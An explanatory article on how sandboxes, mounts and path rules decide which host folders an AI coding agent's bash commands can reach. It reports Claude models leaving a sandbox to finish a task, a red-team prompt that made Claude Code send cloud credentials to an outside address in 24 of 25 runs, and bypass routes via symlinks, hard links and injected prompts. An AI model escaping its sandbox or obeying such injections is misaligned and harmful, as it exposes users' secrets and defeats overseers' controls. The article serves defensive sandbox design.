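# How mounted host directories become visible to an AI agent's bash commands

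## How a model's bash command reaches files

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which let it carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering in text. One common tool is bash, the standard command interpreter on most Linux systems, which an agent can use to list directories, read and change files, run tests and install software. The machine it works on is called the host and is often someone's everyday laptop, so many agent products run bash commands in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can reach. The agent still needs the files it is supposed to work on, so some of the host's directories usually appear inside the sandbox, and the configuration determines which ones.

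Take a user, ana, whose home directory holds four folders:

```
/home/ana/shop       the code of a web shop
/home/ana/payroll    a second project, with salary data
/home/ana/.ssh       keys for logging in to other machines
/home/ana/notes      private notes
```

She asks an agent to fix a bug in `shop`, which is the workspace, the directory the agent is meant to work in. She wants the agent to leave the other three folders alone. Whether its commands can read those folders depends on how she or the agent's maker started the commands, not on her request.

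### From the tool call to the shell and back

Suppose the agent begins with `ls /`, which lists the contents of `/`, the top directory of the file tree. The model cannot run this command itself. *Bash tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for using bash with its Claude models, says that the model's reply contains a tool call, a block of structured text that names the command. The agent harness, the program that passes the model's tool calls to real tools and returns the results, reads the block and writes the command to a bash process that it started earlier. Bash starts `ls` as a child process, which gets the entries of `/` from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and prints their names. The harness sends the output, including any error messages, to the model as a tool result. The model then requests another command or answers the user.

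The bash process stays alive between calls, so a command that changes directory affects the next one. The harness keeps this state, and each request to the model includes nothing about the shell beyond the conversation so far, which contains the earlier outputs. If ana attaches another folder to the sandbox an hour into the task, the model has only the old directory listing until another command produces a new one. Outputs may also be incomplete, because Anthropic advises developers to shorten long ones (its sample code keeps the first 100 lines) and to remove passwords and other secrets before returning them.

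### The identity and file tree of a process

The answer to `ls /` depends on two things that the process has from whoever launched it: a user identity and a file tree.

According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a new process receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs. Running a different program normally leaves the user the same, though a few programs are designed to switch to another. If ana starts the harness from her own terminal, the harness, bash and `ls` all run as ana, and the kernel has no separate category for the agent.

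Every file and directory has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, three each for the owner, members of the group and everyone else. The kernel applies only the set that matches the process. The three bits in a set allow reading, writing and executing. On a directory, the execute bit allows a process to pass through to something inside. Suppose ana's `.ssh` directory has the permissions `rwx------`, which give the owner full access and everyone else none. If ben, another user of the laptop, tries to open a key in it, he gets "Permission denied". The agent's command can open the key because the kernel treats the command as ana's. Permissions separate users from one another, so they don't isolate `shop` from `payroll` when ana owns both. The administrator account, root, ordinarily bypasses these checks.

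A process also inherits its root directory from its parent. This is usually the top of the machine's whole file tree, but a launcher can choose another directory. Another manual page, *path_resolution(7)*, describes how the kernel turns a path into a file. If the path begins with `/`, the kernel starts at the process's root directory and takes one component at a time. For `/home/ana/payroll`, it looks for `home` in the root directory, then for `ana` in `home`, then for `payroll` in `ana`. Before looking for a name in a directory, the kernel checks whether the process may search that directory. If it may not, the lookup ends with "Permission denied". If the name is missing, the lookup ends with "No such file or directory". So when a command gets "Permission denied" for `/root/sensitive-file`, an example from Anthropic's documentation, the file may not exist, because the kernel may have refused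 to search `/root`.

The path in `ls /` has no components to walk through, so the command lists the root directory that the launcher gave to the process. That directory may be the real root of ana's laptop or a small tree that somebody assembled for the agent. The model can only work out which from the names that this and later commands print.

### Mounts, containers and virtual machines

A launcher builds such a tree out of mounts. A mount attaches a file system, or part of one, at a directory, so that its files appear there. For example, if you mount a USB drive at `/mnt`, the drive's files appear under `/mnt`. Anything already in that directory stays on the disk but is hidden until you unmount the drive.

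A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second path without copying it. In *Use bind mounts*, a tutorial for the container software Docker, the reader starts a container with a project folder from the host mounted at `/src`. Running `ls` in the container's root directory then lists `src` alongside `bin`, `etc`, `home` and the other standard directories. A file the reader creates in `/src` also appears in the project folder on the host, and deleting it there removes it from the container.

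Docker's reference page *Bind mounts* warns that these mounts are writable unless the user adds the `readonly` option, so a process in a container can change or delete the host's files through them. By default, Docker also includes any other mounts below the shared folder. If ana keeps an external disk attached at `shop/archive`, sharing `shop` also shares the disk. According to the manual page *mount(2)*, however, the underlying Linux call leaves such mounts out unless the caller asks for them.

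So far every process on the laptop has the same mounts. A Linux mount namespace gives a group of processes its own set of mounts, and so its own file tree. Child processes share their parent's namespace, so a harness can set one up once for bash and everything bash starts. According to *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace starts with a copy of the old list of mounts, so an agent in it can still open `payroll` by the same path as before. To hide that folder, the launcher has to change what is mounted, for instance by building a small tree that holds the system's programs and a bind mount of `/home/ana/shop` at `/workspace`, and making that tree the root. A command that then tries to open `/home/ana/payroll` gets "No such file or directory", although the folder is still on the host. Linux can pass new mounts from one namespace to another if the administrator has marked them as shared, so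 a disk that ana plugs in later may appear in the agent's tree, though Docker turns this off by default.

A container is a group of processes that runs on the host's kernel but has its own file tree and usually some other limits. A virtual machine, according to the trade publisher TechTarget, runs a complete operating system of its own on hardware that a program called a hypervisor imitates. This inner system is called the guest. If ana runs the agent in a virtual machine, `ls /` lists the guest's root directory, and the agent can't see her laptop's files until some mechanism shares them with the guest.

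The two can be nested. Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine and handles the sharing automatically. On a Mac, it shares `shop` from the host to the guest, then from the guest to the container, where commands can use it like any other directory.

### What a boundary protects against

Ana told the agent to work only on `shop`, so she could reasonably ask why she needs any of this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a report by the company's engineers on their own agents, sorts security risks by where the harmful action starts.

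A user can cause harm through malice or carelessness. For example, Ana asks the agent to clean up old files and approves a command she does not understand, which deletes her notes.

A model can overstep its task without anyone asking it to. For example, if a test in `shop` needs a database password, the agent might look for one in `payroll`. Better models may not fix this. Anthropic expects them to make fewer plain mistakes but to be better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid, and mentions Claude models that left a sandbox to complete a task.

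A harmful command can also come from an outsider, usually through prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions. For example, the documentation of a package that `shop` uses might contain instructions for agents to send out the user's SSH keys.

Limiting the file tree works the same way in all these cases because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If `.ssh` is not in the tree, no command can read the keys in it. Training and filters, by contrast, only change how likely the agent is to try. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model.

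Those rates are low, but the result was very different in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to send the contents of a file with cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise used a single prompt, so this is not a general failure rate. It shows a gap in defences that look for instructions at odds with the user's wishes, since here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the transfer, by keeping the credentials folder out of reach or by blocking the outgoing connection.

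Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues for limits on both network and file access, because without network limits an agent under an attacker's influence could send out any key it can read, and without file limits it could get around the network limits. Neither kind of limit protects `shop` itself, since the agent must be able to change the code there and can therefore damage it.

### Why approval prompts were not enough

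The alternative is to have a person review each command before the harness runs it. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote to them, ran most bash commands or used the network. Anthropic thought this workable because the typical user was a developer who could judge a command on sight.

Within weeks, Anthropic noticed what it calls approval fatigue: the more prompts people see, the less attention they give each one. Users approved roughly 93% of prompts in its usage data. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably harmless and a careful user would approve most of it too. Showing that fatigue does damage would require a count of the harmful commands people approved, which Anthropic doesn't give. The worry is still sensible, because someone who has already approved dozens of prompts is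 poorly placed to catch a harmful one.

Permission prompts also did not cover every command that reads files. In October 2025, Claude Code ran some commands without asking, including `cat`, which prints a file's contents, so even an attentive user had no chance to refuse them. Automatic checks can also let such commands through. The sample code in Anthropic's bash documentation accepts only commands from a short list, but the list includes `ls`, `cat` and `find`, and the code does not check which directory they are used on. The documentation describes this check as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and calls isolation in a container or virtual machine the real control.

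Anthropic added a sandbox around Claude Code's bash tool. Commands that stay within the sandbox run without a prompt, but the user still has to decide whether to allow any that go outside it. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but the announcement does not say how many people or sessions that covers. The figure also doesn't measure security, since turning off all prompts would reduce them even further without making anything safer. It does suggest that most of the commands people had been approving could run within the sandbox's limits, which leaves users fewer decisions to get wrong.

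By default, the sandbox restricted the network and blocked changes to files outside the working directory, but it let commands read them. Unless ana added a rule of her own, a command working on `shop` could still read `payroll`, the notes and the SSH keys.

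## Sandboxes that deny paths and sandboxes that leave them out

Ana can keep the agent's commands out of `payroll` in two ways. One is a path rule, a setting that allows or denies reading or writing at a named path. The commands still run in the host's file tree, which includes `payroll`, but the operating system blocks the forbidden operations. The other is a constructed view, a file tree that contains only what somebody mounted into it. If nobody mounts `payroll`, no path in the tree leads to it, so the sandbox needs no rule about it.

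The difference matters most for folders that nobody thought to list. If ana denies reads of `payroll`, `notes` and `.ssh`, a folder she creates next week is readable until she adds it to the list. In a constructed view, the new folder is absent unless it lies inside something already mounted. Path rules can give the same protection if they deny everything and then allow a few paths, so anyone reviewing a sandbox should check how it treats unlisted folders.

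### What a blocked command reports

Suppose `payroll` contains a file named `salaries.csv` and the agent tries to print it with `cat`. Depending on the sandbox, the command fails with one of these messages (on a Mac, ana's home directory would be `/Users/ana`):

```
cat: /Users/ana/payroll/salaries.csv: Operation not permitted
cat: /home/ana/payroll/salaries.csv: Permission denied
cat: /home/ana/payroll/salaries.csv: No such file or directory
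```

A path rule on macOS usually produces "Operation not permitted". Landlock, a Linux mechanism for path rules, produces "Permission denied", the message ben got when he tried to open ana's key. A constructed view produces "No such file or directory", the same message as a misspelt name.

A sandbox that leaves a path out reveals less than one that denies it, but the resulting error is easier to misunderstand. A model that reads "Operation not permitted" can infer that something is blocking access and ask ana about it. If it reads "No such file or directory", it may reasonably conclude that the file doesn't exist and report that to her, or create a replacement.

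The error messages are only clues to how a sandbox works. According to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), a technical overview of Apple's mechanism, whoever writes the rules can change the error code that a denial returns. A path can also be readable but not writable. If the launcher mounted a folder read-only, `cat` can read a file in it, but an attempt to change the file fails with "Read-only file system".

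### Path rules on macOS: Seatbelt

Seatbelt is an informal name for the sandbox interface built into macOS. It differs from the App Sandbox, which, as Chromium's documentation explains, applies to apps from the Mac App Store. A program that uses Seatbelt supplies a profile, a short text with its rules. This one would allow everything except reading `payroll`:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/payroll"))
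```

The word `subpath` covers the folder and everything below it. Apple publishes no official documentation for this language, so two Chromium engineers, kerrnel and rsesek, described the parts they needed in a 2020 design document.

*Sandboxing on macOS* explains that a system library compiles such a profile into a small program of tests, each leading to another test or to "allow" or "deny". The process being sandboxed then passes the compiled profile to the Sandbox kernel extension, which runs inside the macOS kernel. A process can apply a profile only to itself, so to sandbox bash, a harness has to start a helper that applies the profile and then runs bash.

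When `cat` tries to open `salaries.csv`, the kernel calls the extension early in handling the request. The extension first checks a policy that covers every process on the Mac, then this process's profile. The path matches the `deny` line, so the request fails, and the extension writes a message to the system log. That log can help ana find which rule stopped a command.

A process can't remove its sandbox, and any process it starts inherits the sandbox. Apple's *SANDBOX(7)* (2010), the system's manual page, says the kernel generally enforces the rules only when a process acquires a resource. A process that opened a file before it was sandboxed can keep using that file, so a launcher should close files that bash doesn't need.

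Sandboxed commands still run on the same macOS kernel as ana's other programs. Apple has deprecated this way of sandboxing and recommends the App Sandbox, although its own software still uses the older interface. A product that relies on Seatbelt therefore depends on behaviour that Apple doesn't document and could change.

### Path rules on Linux: Landlock

Landlock does a similar job in the Linux kernel. Its documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), describes three steps. First, a program declares the kinds of action it wants to restrict, such as reading files, listing directories and writing. Then it adds rules that allow some of those actions under particular directories. Finally, it has the kernel enforce the rules on the program. From then on, the kernel refuses any declared action that no rule allows.

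For ana, the rules might allow reading files and running programs under `/usr`, and reading and writing under `/home/ana/shop`. She would not have to mention `payroll`. But if she allowed reading under `/home/ana`, she could not add an exception for `payroll` in the same set of rules, because an action is allowed if a rule for any directory along the path allows it. Salaün recommends attaching rights as far down the directory tree as possible, which here means listing `shop` and any other folder the agent needs.

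As with Seatbelt, child processes inherit the restrictions and cannot remove them. A process can add more sets of rules, but an action must then be allowed by all of them as well as by the ordinary file permissions. The host's kernel enforces the rules, and the sandboxed commands share that kernel with everything else on the laptop.

Landlock can block access to a file but doesn't hide it, because it currently can't restrict `stat`, the call that returns a file's size, owner and modification time. A command that can't open `salaries.csv` or list its folder can still guess the name and learn that the file exists and when ana last changed it. The process can also keep using any files it opened before the rules took effect.

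Older kernels don't support Landlock, and on those Salaün's sample code prints an error and carries on without a sandbox. This suits a program that treats the sandbox as an extra precaution, but an agent harness that depends on the sandbox should refuse to start, or at least warn the user.

### Three configurations in bubblewrap

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that builds a file tree and starts another program in it. According to the Arch Linux manual page *BWRAP(1)*, it begins with a new mount namespace whose root directory is empty and held in memory. Command-line options then fill the tree in the order they appear. `--bind` makes a host directory appear at a chosen path, `--ro-bind` does so read-only, and `--tmpfs` adds an empty temporary directory. The temporary tree disappears when the last process in the sandbox exits.

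Configuration A gives ana's agent the whole host read-only, with `shop` writable:

```
bwrap --unshare-pid --new-session \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
  --chdir /home/ana/shop bash
```

The second line puts the host's entire tree into the sandbox, and the fourth places a writable `shop` on top of the read-only one. If the order were reversed, the host's tree would cover the writable folder, and the agent could not change the code. The options on the first line hide the host's other processes and stop commands from sending keystrokes to ana's terminal.

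Configuration B mounts only `shop`, at `/workspace`:

```
bwrap --unshare-pid --new-session \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --bind /home/ana/shop /workspace \
  --chdir /workspace bash
```

Here the host supplies `/usr`, which holds most of the system's programs, and the symbolic links let those programs find their files in the usual places. A real project would probably need a few more read-only mounts, such as one for the certificates in `/etc`. Ana's home directory is missing altogether.

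Configuration C is B with one mistake. The `--bind` line names her home directory instead of the project:

```
  --bind /home/ana /workspace \
```

This can easily happen when a script mounts the current directory and ana starts it from her home directory. The results differ as follows:

| Attempt | A: host read-only, `shop` writable | B: `shop` at `/workspace` | C: home at `/workspace` |
|---|---|---|---|
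| Edit the web shop's code | Works | Works | Works |
| Read `/home/ana/payroll/salaries.csv` | Works | No such file or directory | No such file or directory |
| Read `/workspace/payroll/salaries.csv` | No such file or directory | No such file or directory | Works |
| Change the salary data | Read-only file system | No path to the file | Works |
| Read the SSH keys | Works | No path to the keys | Works |

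Although C is a constructed view, it is worse than A for `payroll` because commands can change the salary data as well as read it. Trying to open `/home/ana/payroll` doesn't reveal this, because ana gets "No such file or directory" in both B and C. To tell them apart, she has to look at the list of mounts or the contents of `/workspace`.

Configuration A takes about as many words to write in bubblewrap as B, so knowing that an agent runs in bubblewrap doesn't tell you what its commands can read. According to its README, bubblewrap has no security policy of its own, and the protection is "entirely determined by the arguments" the caller passes. Configuration A is ordinary enough to appear on ArchWiki, a community guide for Arch Linux users, where an example starts a simple bash sandbox by binding the host's whole tree read-only. Some callers don't want protection. The manual page mentions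 the games platform Steam, which uses bubblewrap to rearrange files for a program, and there is an option to declare that a sandbox is not a security boundary.

In all three configurations, the host's kernel enforces the limits. Child processes see the same directory tree as bash, and the commands share the kernel with the rest of the laptop. Bubblewrap accesses files as the user who started it, so A doesn't expose files that ana couldn't read herself. None of the three blocks the network, so in A and C a command could read the SSH keys and send them to another machine, unless ana adds `--unshare-net`, which cuts the sandbox off from outside networks.

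### Combining rules with mounts

Ana might prefer A because the agent can use everything installed on her laptop, but still want to protect `payroll`. Bubblewrap has no option that denies a path, but she can add `--tmpfs /home/ana/payroll` after the line that mounts the host, which covers the folder with an empty one. Listing `payroll` then shows an empty folder, and opening `salaries.csv` fails with "No such file or directory".

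The mechanisms also differ in when they check paths. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, denies writes to certain sensitive files inside a project. According to Anthropic, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the rule also covers copies of those files that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch. It reliably covers the top of the project and makes a limited search for copies deeper down, but it misses any that appear later, for example when the agent downloads another code repository. Anthropic advises Linux users to review what the session created.

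On Linux, write permission works only for paths that exist at launch, because bubblewrap can't bind a directory that doesn't exist. Two users with identical settings files may therefore have different protection if their operating systems differ.

A sandbox can also combine Landlock with mounts. If a launcher bind-mounts `shop` at `/workspace`, a Landlock rule attached to `shop` applies at both paths, because both lead to the same files.

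### Docker containers

With Docker, ana could get the equivalent of B in one line:

```
docker run --rm -it -v /home/ana/shop:/workspace -w /workspace node:lts bash
```

The part after `-v` names the host folder, then the path where it appears in the container. Most of the rest of the container's file tree comes from `node:lts`, a ready-made image that contains Linux programs and the Node.js software her shop might use. Docker automatically adds a few host files, such as `/etc/resolv.conf`, which programs use to look up internet addresses.

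Docker's background service sets up the mounts, and the Linux kernel enforces them. Processes started in the container get the same directory tree. On a Linux laptop, they share the host's kernel, whereas Docker Desktop runs them in a virtual machine.

Using `-v /home/ana:/workspace` produces C. Adding `-v /:/host:ro` to the original command mounts the host's whole tree at `/host`, which exposes as much as A. You can't tell which of ana's files are visible just from knowing that a sandbox is a container or uses bubblewrap.

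A misspelt path is less dangerous but confusing. If ana types `shpo` for `shop`, Docker creates an empty directory of that name on the host and mounts it, so the agent finds an empty workspace. The longer `--mount` option stops with an error instead, so it is better for scripts. After starting a container, ana can run `docker inspect` on it to see the source and destination of each mount and whether the container can write to it, which would reveal configuration C.

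### gVisor and the host's kernel

The sandboxes described so far let commands make system calls (requests such as "open this file") directly to the host's kernel, which blocks the forbidden ones. But if the kernel has a security bug in a call that the sandbox permits, a hostile program might exploit that bug to get past the sandbox's limits.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts another program in between. gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls this program the Sentry. It does the work of a kernel for the sandboxed commands, using its own version of Linux's functions written in a different programming language. When a command makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it. The Sentry sometimes has to ask the host's kernel for something, but it can make only a limited set of calls and never passes on a command's call unchanged. Child processes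 exist in the Sentry's own process table, so they start inside the sandbox too. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel.

File access goes through a separate process, the Gofer. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, the Gofer owns the container's file system and by default gives the Sentry an open handle for each mount. The Sentry can open files beneath those handles but cannot reach the rest of the host.

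The configuration again determines which directories the Gofer offers. `runsc do`, a command for trying out gVisor quickly, gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's entire file system, much like A without the writable project. When gVisor runs containers for Docker, it exposes only the paths listed in the container's configuration, as in B. The developers recommend the Docker route for anyone testing gVisor's security, and note that an attacker who takes over a program in the sandbox can still use whatever the sandbox was set up to reach. If ana mounts her home directory by mistake, the second kernel does not protect the salary data.

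gVisor can also separate reading from lasting changes. By default, it keeps changes to the container's own root file system in a temporary layer, while changes to mounted folders reach the host. An administrator can extend the temporary layer to all mounts. The agent could then edit `shop` freely without affecting ana's copy, but she would need some other way to get the finished work out.

### Virtual machines and VirtioFS

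In a virtual machine, the guest's own kernel handles the commands' system calls, and the hypervisor limits what the guest can reach outside. These limits apply to every process in the guest, including any child process that bash starts. gVisor's introduction describes virtual machines as the gold standard of isolation, though they use more memory and processing power.

VirtioFS provides the way back to the host's files. It is a file system through which a virtual machine reads and writes host directories, and setting it up takes one step on each side. crosvm's *Fs*, a page from the manual of an open-source program for running virtual machines, shows both. Adapted to ana's project, they look like this:

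```
on the host:   crosvm run --shared-dir "/home/ana/shop:shopfiles:type=fs" ...
in the guest:  mount -t virtiofs shopfiles /workspace
```

The host command shares a directory and gives it a label, here `shopfiles`. The guest uses the label to mount the directory at any path, here `/workspace`. If the agent creates a file in `/workspace`, the file appears in `shop` on the host.

The guest's mounts determine where ordinary commands find the files, but the program on the host determines which files the guest can obtain. Both settings need checking, because if the guest mounts only part of what the host shares, its mount list may make the sandbox look more restrictive than it is.

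Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, which run each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and let the user choose what to share with it. Ana could start a sandbox without a project folder, and the agent would work on files inside the virtual machine. She could mount `shop` directly, so that every change appears on her laptop immediately. Or she could use clone mode, which gives the agent read-only access to her repository and a private copy to edit.

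Clone mode prevents the agent from changing the repository but not from reading it. The read-only mount covers the whole working directory, including files that ana has told Git to ignore. If `shop` contains a `.env` file with database passwords, the agent can read it. Docker recommends keeping such secrets outside the project.

Direct mounting can still expose a file outside the mounted folder through a hard link, which is a second name for the same file. If a file in `shop` is a hard link to one in `notes`, the agent can read and change the note through its name in `shop`, even though `notes` isn't mounted. Docker's access rules check the path the agent uses, so they don't detect the other name. Hard links across unrelated folders are probably uncommon on a laptop like ana's, but they are worth checking for when a shared folder is near sensitive ones.

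### How Anthropic uses the mechanisms in three products

In its May 2026 account of agent containment, Anthropic describes a different arrangement for each of three products.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The file system lasts for one session, and nothing from the user's computer is mounted, so Claude can't reach Ana's `payroll` unless she uploads it. The container needs to protect Anthropic's own host and other customers' data.

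Claude Code runs on the user's machine and sandboxes bash with Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. By default, commands can read ana's other folders but not change them, as in configuration A. Bubblewrap could also have been used to build configuration B, so `payroll` is exposed because of a choice about what a coding agent needs, not because of a weakness in bubblewrap.

Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, originally ran in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The only host folders visible inside it were the workspace folder the user selected and a `.claude` folder. This is close to B, with one extra folder. Passwords and keys in the Mac's keychain stayed on the host. Cowork can mount a folder read-only, with full write access, or with permission to write but not delete. The last option would have prevented a clean-up that went too far from deleting ana's files.

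The strength of a sandbox and the amount of data it exposes need separate checks. The gVisor container and the virtual machine are harder to break out of than a bubblewrap sandbox. But if ana selected her whole home directory as Cowork's workspace, Cowork could change her salary data, a change that Claude Code's weaker sandbox would block.

Anthropic also compares who can make exceptions to the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A user who clicks "allow" too quickly, or an injected prompt that is persuasive enough, can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. In Cowork's original design, the harness ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside it had the authority to let a command out.

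A process's restrictions pass to its children but never to its parent, so Claude Code's bash sandbox covers only bash and whatever bash starts. The built-in tools for reading and editing files belong to the harness and run directly on the host, as do hooks (commands the user has set to run automatically) and any local servers that provide extra tools. A test with `cat` therefore doesn't show what the file-reading tool can open. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's own sandbox runtime.

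These are Anthropic's descriptions of its own products. It has published the runtime's source code, so outsiders can check how the runtime sets up the mounts and rules. Researchers who took the Cowork application apart provide some independent evidence about how it works.

### A folder mounted in Cowork

Pluto Security examined Cowork's log files, application code and virtual machine image on a Mac. The guest ran Ubuntu Linux, and each session had its own user account with a randomly generated name. When the agent wanted files from the Mac, it called a tool that requested a directory, and the application asked the user for permission. After the user approved the desktop folder, the log recorded the approval, added the folder to the session and ended with this line:

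```
Mounted directory: /Users/username/Desktop -> /sessions/<name>/mnt/Desktop
```

The left path is on the host and the right path is in the guest, where `<name>` stands for the session. A command in the guest could then list the desktop's files under `/sessions`, but `/Users/username/Desktop` did not exist in the guest. The agent asked for directories five times in one session, so more host directories could become visible in the guest as it worked.

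The analysis is undated and describes the agent as running inside the virtual machine. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed that design by moving the harness onto the host, because Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that the agent runs is still confined to the virtual machine, so the company judged the effect on security to be minimal.

That reasoning applies better to bash commands than to the agent's other tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a later help page for administrators, Cowork now reads and writes files in connected folders directly on the host, and a permission system in the application enforces the folder limits. Only shell commands and code that Claude writes run in the guest. So if ana connects `shop`, a bash command works in a constructed view, while the file tool works on the host's tree under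 path rules that the application checks.

Anthropic warns that symbolic links, which are small files that redirect to another path, can get around the application's path checks. If `shop` contains a link to `payroll` and the application checks only the link's own location, it will allow the request because the link is inside `shop`, and the request will open the salary data. The application can prevent this by following the link first and then checking where it leads.

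According to the help page, organisations that joined during Cowork's research preview stay on the older architecture until Anthropic migrates them. Pluto Security's log line is good evidence of how the older version mounted a folder, but the path may differ in current versions. In either version, if ana approved `/Users/ana` instead of `/Users/ana/shop`, she would recreate configuration C inside a virtual machine.

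## Why host directories are shared with the sandbox

To expose as little as possible, ana would mount only `shop`. Configuration B comes close, but it also needs `/usr` from the host, and the agent still lacks other things it needs to install a package or push its work. Sharing another directory usually provides what is missing. She can often provide it another way, but that takes more setup or slows the agent down.

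### The project

The agent needs the web shop's code to fix it. The simplest arrangement is to mount the project writable, as Docker Sandboxes do in direct mode, because ana sees each change at once and can test it with her usual tools. But `sbx run`, the command that starts an agent, shares the current directory if she gives no path, so running it that way from `/home/ana` would produce configuration C inside a virtual machine.

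Clone mode adds a step, because the agent's edits stay in its private clone of the repository. Docker makes this clone available to the host as a Git remote, from which Git can download commits. Ana fetches the agent's commits, reviews them and merges the ones she wants. Meanwhile she can keep working in `shop`, or run several agents on it, without their Git commands interfering with hers. But a Git clone normally contains only committed files, so it would lack her uncommitted edits and any installed packages that Git ignores. The agent can read those files through the read-only mount, but it would probably have to install the packages again.

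In mountless mode, the agent has no project folder from the host. Its files survive restarts of the virtual machine, but Docker deletes them when ana removes the sandbox. This mode suits a task that starts from nothing or from public code. To use it for `shop`, ana would have to move the code in and the result out through a service such as GitHub. If the repository is private, the agent would need a credential instead of a mount.

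A project can also depend on files outside its own folder. Git can check out a second branch in a separate folder, called a linked worktree, which keeps its history in the main repository's `.git` directory. An agent in the worktree can't commit unless it can write to that directory. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox automatically allows those writes, except to the repository's hooks and configuration file. Anyone who builds a sandbox by hand has to make the main `.git` directory writable as well.

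### Programs, libraries and package caches

The shop's tests need Node.js, which needs system libraries. Without `/usr` or a replacement for it, even `ls` doesn't run. Most of these files are identical on every machine with the same operating system, so letting the agent read them reveals little about ana.

But developers also install programs in their home directories. The software company makandra found this when it denied Claude Code's commands access to the home directory. Its *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* lists the folders it then allowed again, including those of rbenv and nvm (which manage versions of Ruby and Node.js), corepack (which manages JavaScript package managers) and Playwright (which runs browsers for tests). Ana would need a similar list and would probably discover some of the entries only when a build failed.

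*Deliberately exposed and out of scope*, part of the documentation for a bubblewrap sandbox built around Claude Code, describes a less selective approach. The sandbox mounts nearly all of `~/.local/share`, so plugins and Python versions installed on the host work without an entry for each one. It leaves out all but a few folders in `~/.config` because programs usually keep credentials there. This saves work, but if one of ana's programs stored a token under `~/.local/share` instead, the sandbox would expose it.

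Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a middle option. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature in which `:minimal` stands for the paths that common tools need and `:root` for the whole file system. OpenAI maintains the minimal list, so ana would only have to add anything unusual she had installed.

A container image supplies its own programs instead of using the host's, so someone has to make sure their versions match those on the laptop. On a Mac there is little choice but to supply separate programs, because a Linux container or virtual machine can't run Mac programs.

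Package managers also keep copies of what they download, and the bubblewrap sandbox mounts `~/.cache` writable so that tools can reuse them. Without a cache, the agent has to download the shop's packages in every new sandbox. This takes time and requires access to a package registry, so ana would be replacing file access with network access. If the agent has its own cache, only the first run is slow. A separate cache is also safer than sharing hers, because her builds might later run something that the agent had put there.

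### Credentials

An agent can edit code without passwords or keys, but it needs them to push a branch, install a private package or change something in a cloud account. The bubblewrap sandbox therefore mounts the folders where `gh` and `glab`, the command-line programs for GitHub and GitLab, keep their tokens. Without them, `gh` would be logged out and a push would require a new login. A user could leave the tokens out and push the finished work herself, but that would interrupt her, and an agent that needs the results of tests run on GitHub would have to wait for her to push.

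Docker Sandboxes can supply a credential without sharing its file. A proxy on the host forwards the sandbox's network traffic and adds the authentication header to requests for AI services. The agent can use these services, but the credential never enters the virtual machine, so a command that searches the files there can't find it. This only works for traffic that goes through this proxy, and some programs don't use it.

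Leaving out a file that contains a secret doesn't protect the secret if the launcher also passes it in an environment variable, a named value that a process inherits from its parent. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* describes a container that shares only the project folder with the host, and warns that an agent with shell access can still read secrets in environment variables. So Ana should check the environment variables she passes to the sandbox as well as what she mounts.

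### The agent's settings and extra folders

Claude Code keeps its settings and other state in `~/.claude`, and account details, including a login token, in `~/.claude.json`. The bubblewrap sandbox mounts both as writable. Without `~/.claude.json`, Claude Code would ask the user to log in at every launch.

This need arises because the sandbox contains the whole harness, whereas Claude Code's own sandbox leaves the harness on the host. Ana could also give a fully sandboxed agent a separate settings folder, which would keep records of her other projects out of the agent's reach but require another login and a second set of preferences. The bubblewrap sandbox instead shares one folder among all the development containers that mount it.

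Docker can also share a store of skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents load for particular tasks. Supported agents may receive this store even in a mountless sandbox. Docker's security overview describes the default access as read-only in one passage and read-write in another, so ana should set the mode with the `--skills` option.

Extra reference folders are the easiest shared directories to justify individually. Suppose ana has a folder of documentation for the payment service that `shop` uses. Without access to it, the agent might guess how the service works. She could copy the documentation into `shop`, but the copy would go out of date.

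OpenClaw, an open-source agent, makes the user name each extra folder. OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* uses entries like this one, adapted to ana's case:

```
"/home/ana/payment-docs:/reference:ro"
```

The format is the same as for Docker's `-v` option, and `ro` makes the folder read-only. Because the folder is outside the agent's workspace, ana must also turn on the `dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources` setting. Even then, OpenClaw refuses to mount certain system directories, credential locations and Docker's control socket, which a process can use to control the Docker service. These checks catch some serious mistakes, but a list of known locations is unlikely to include a folder such as `payroll`.

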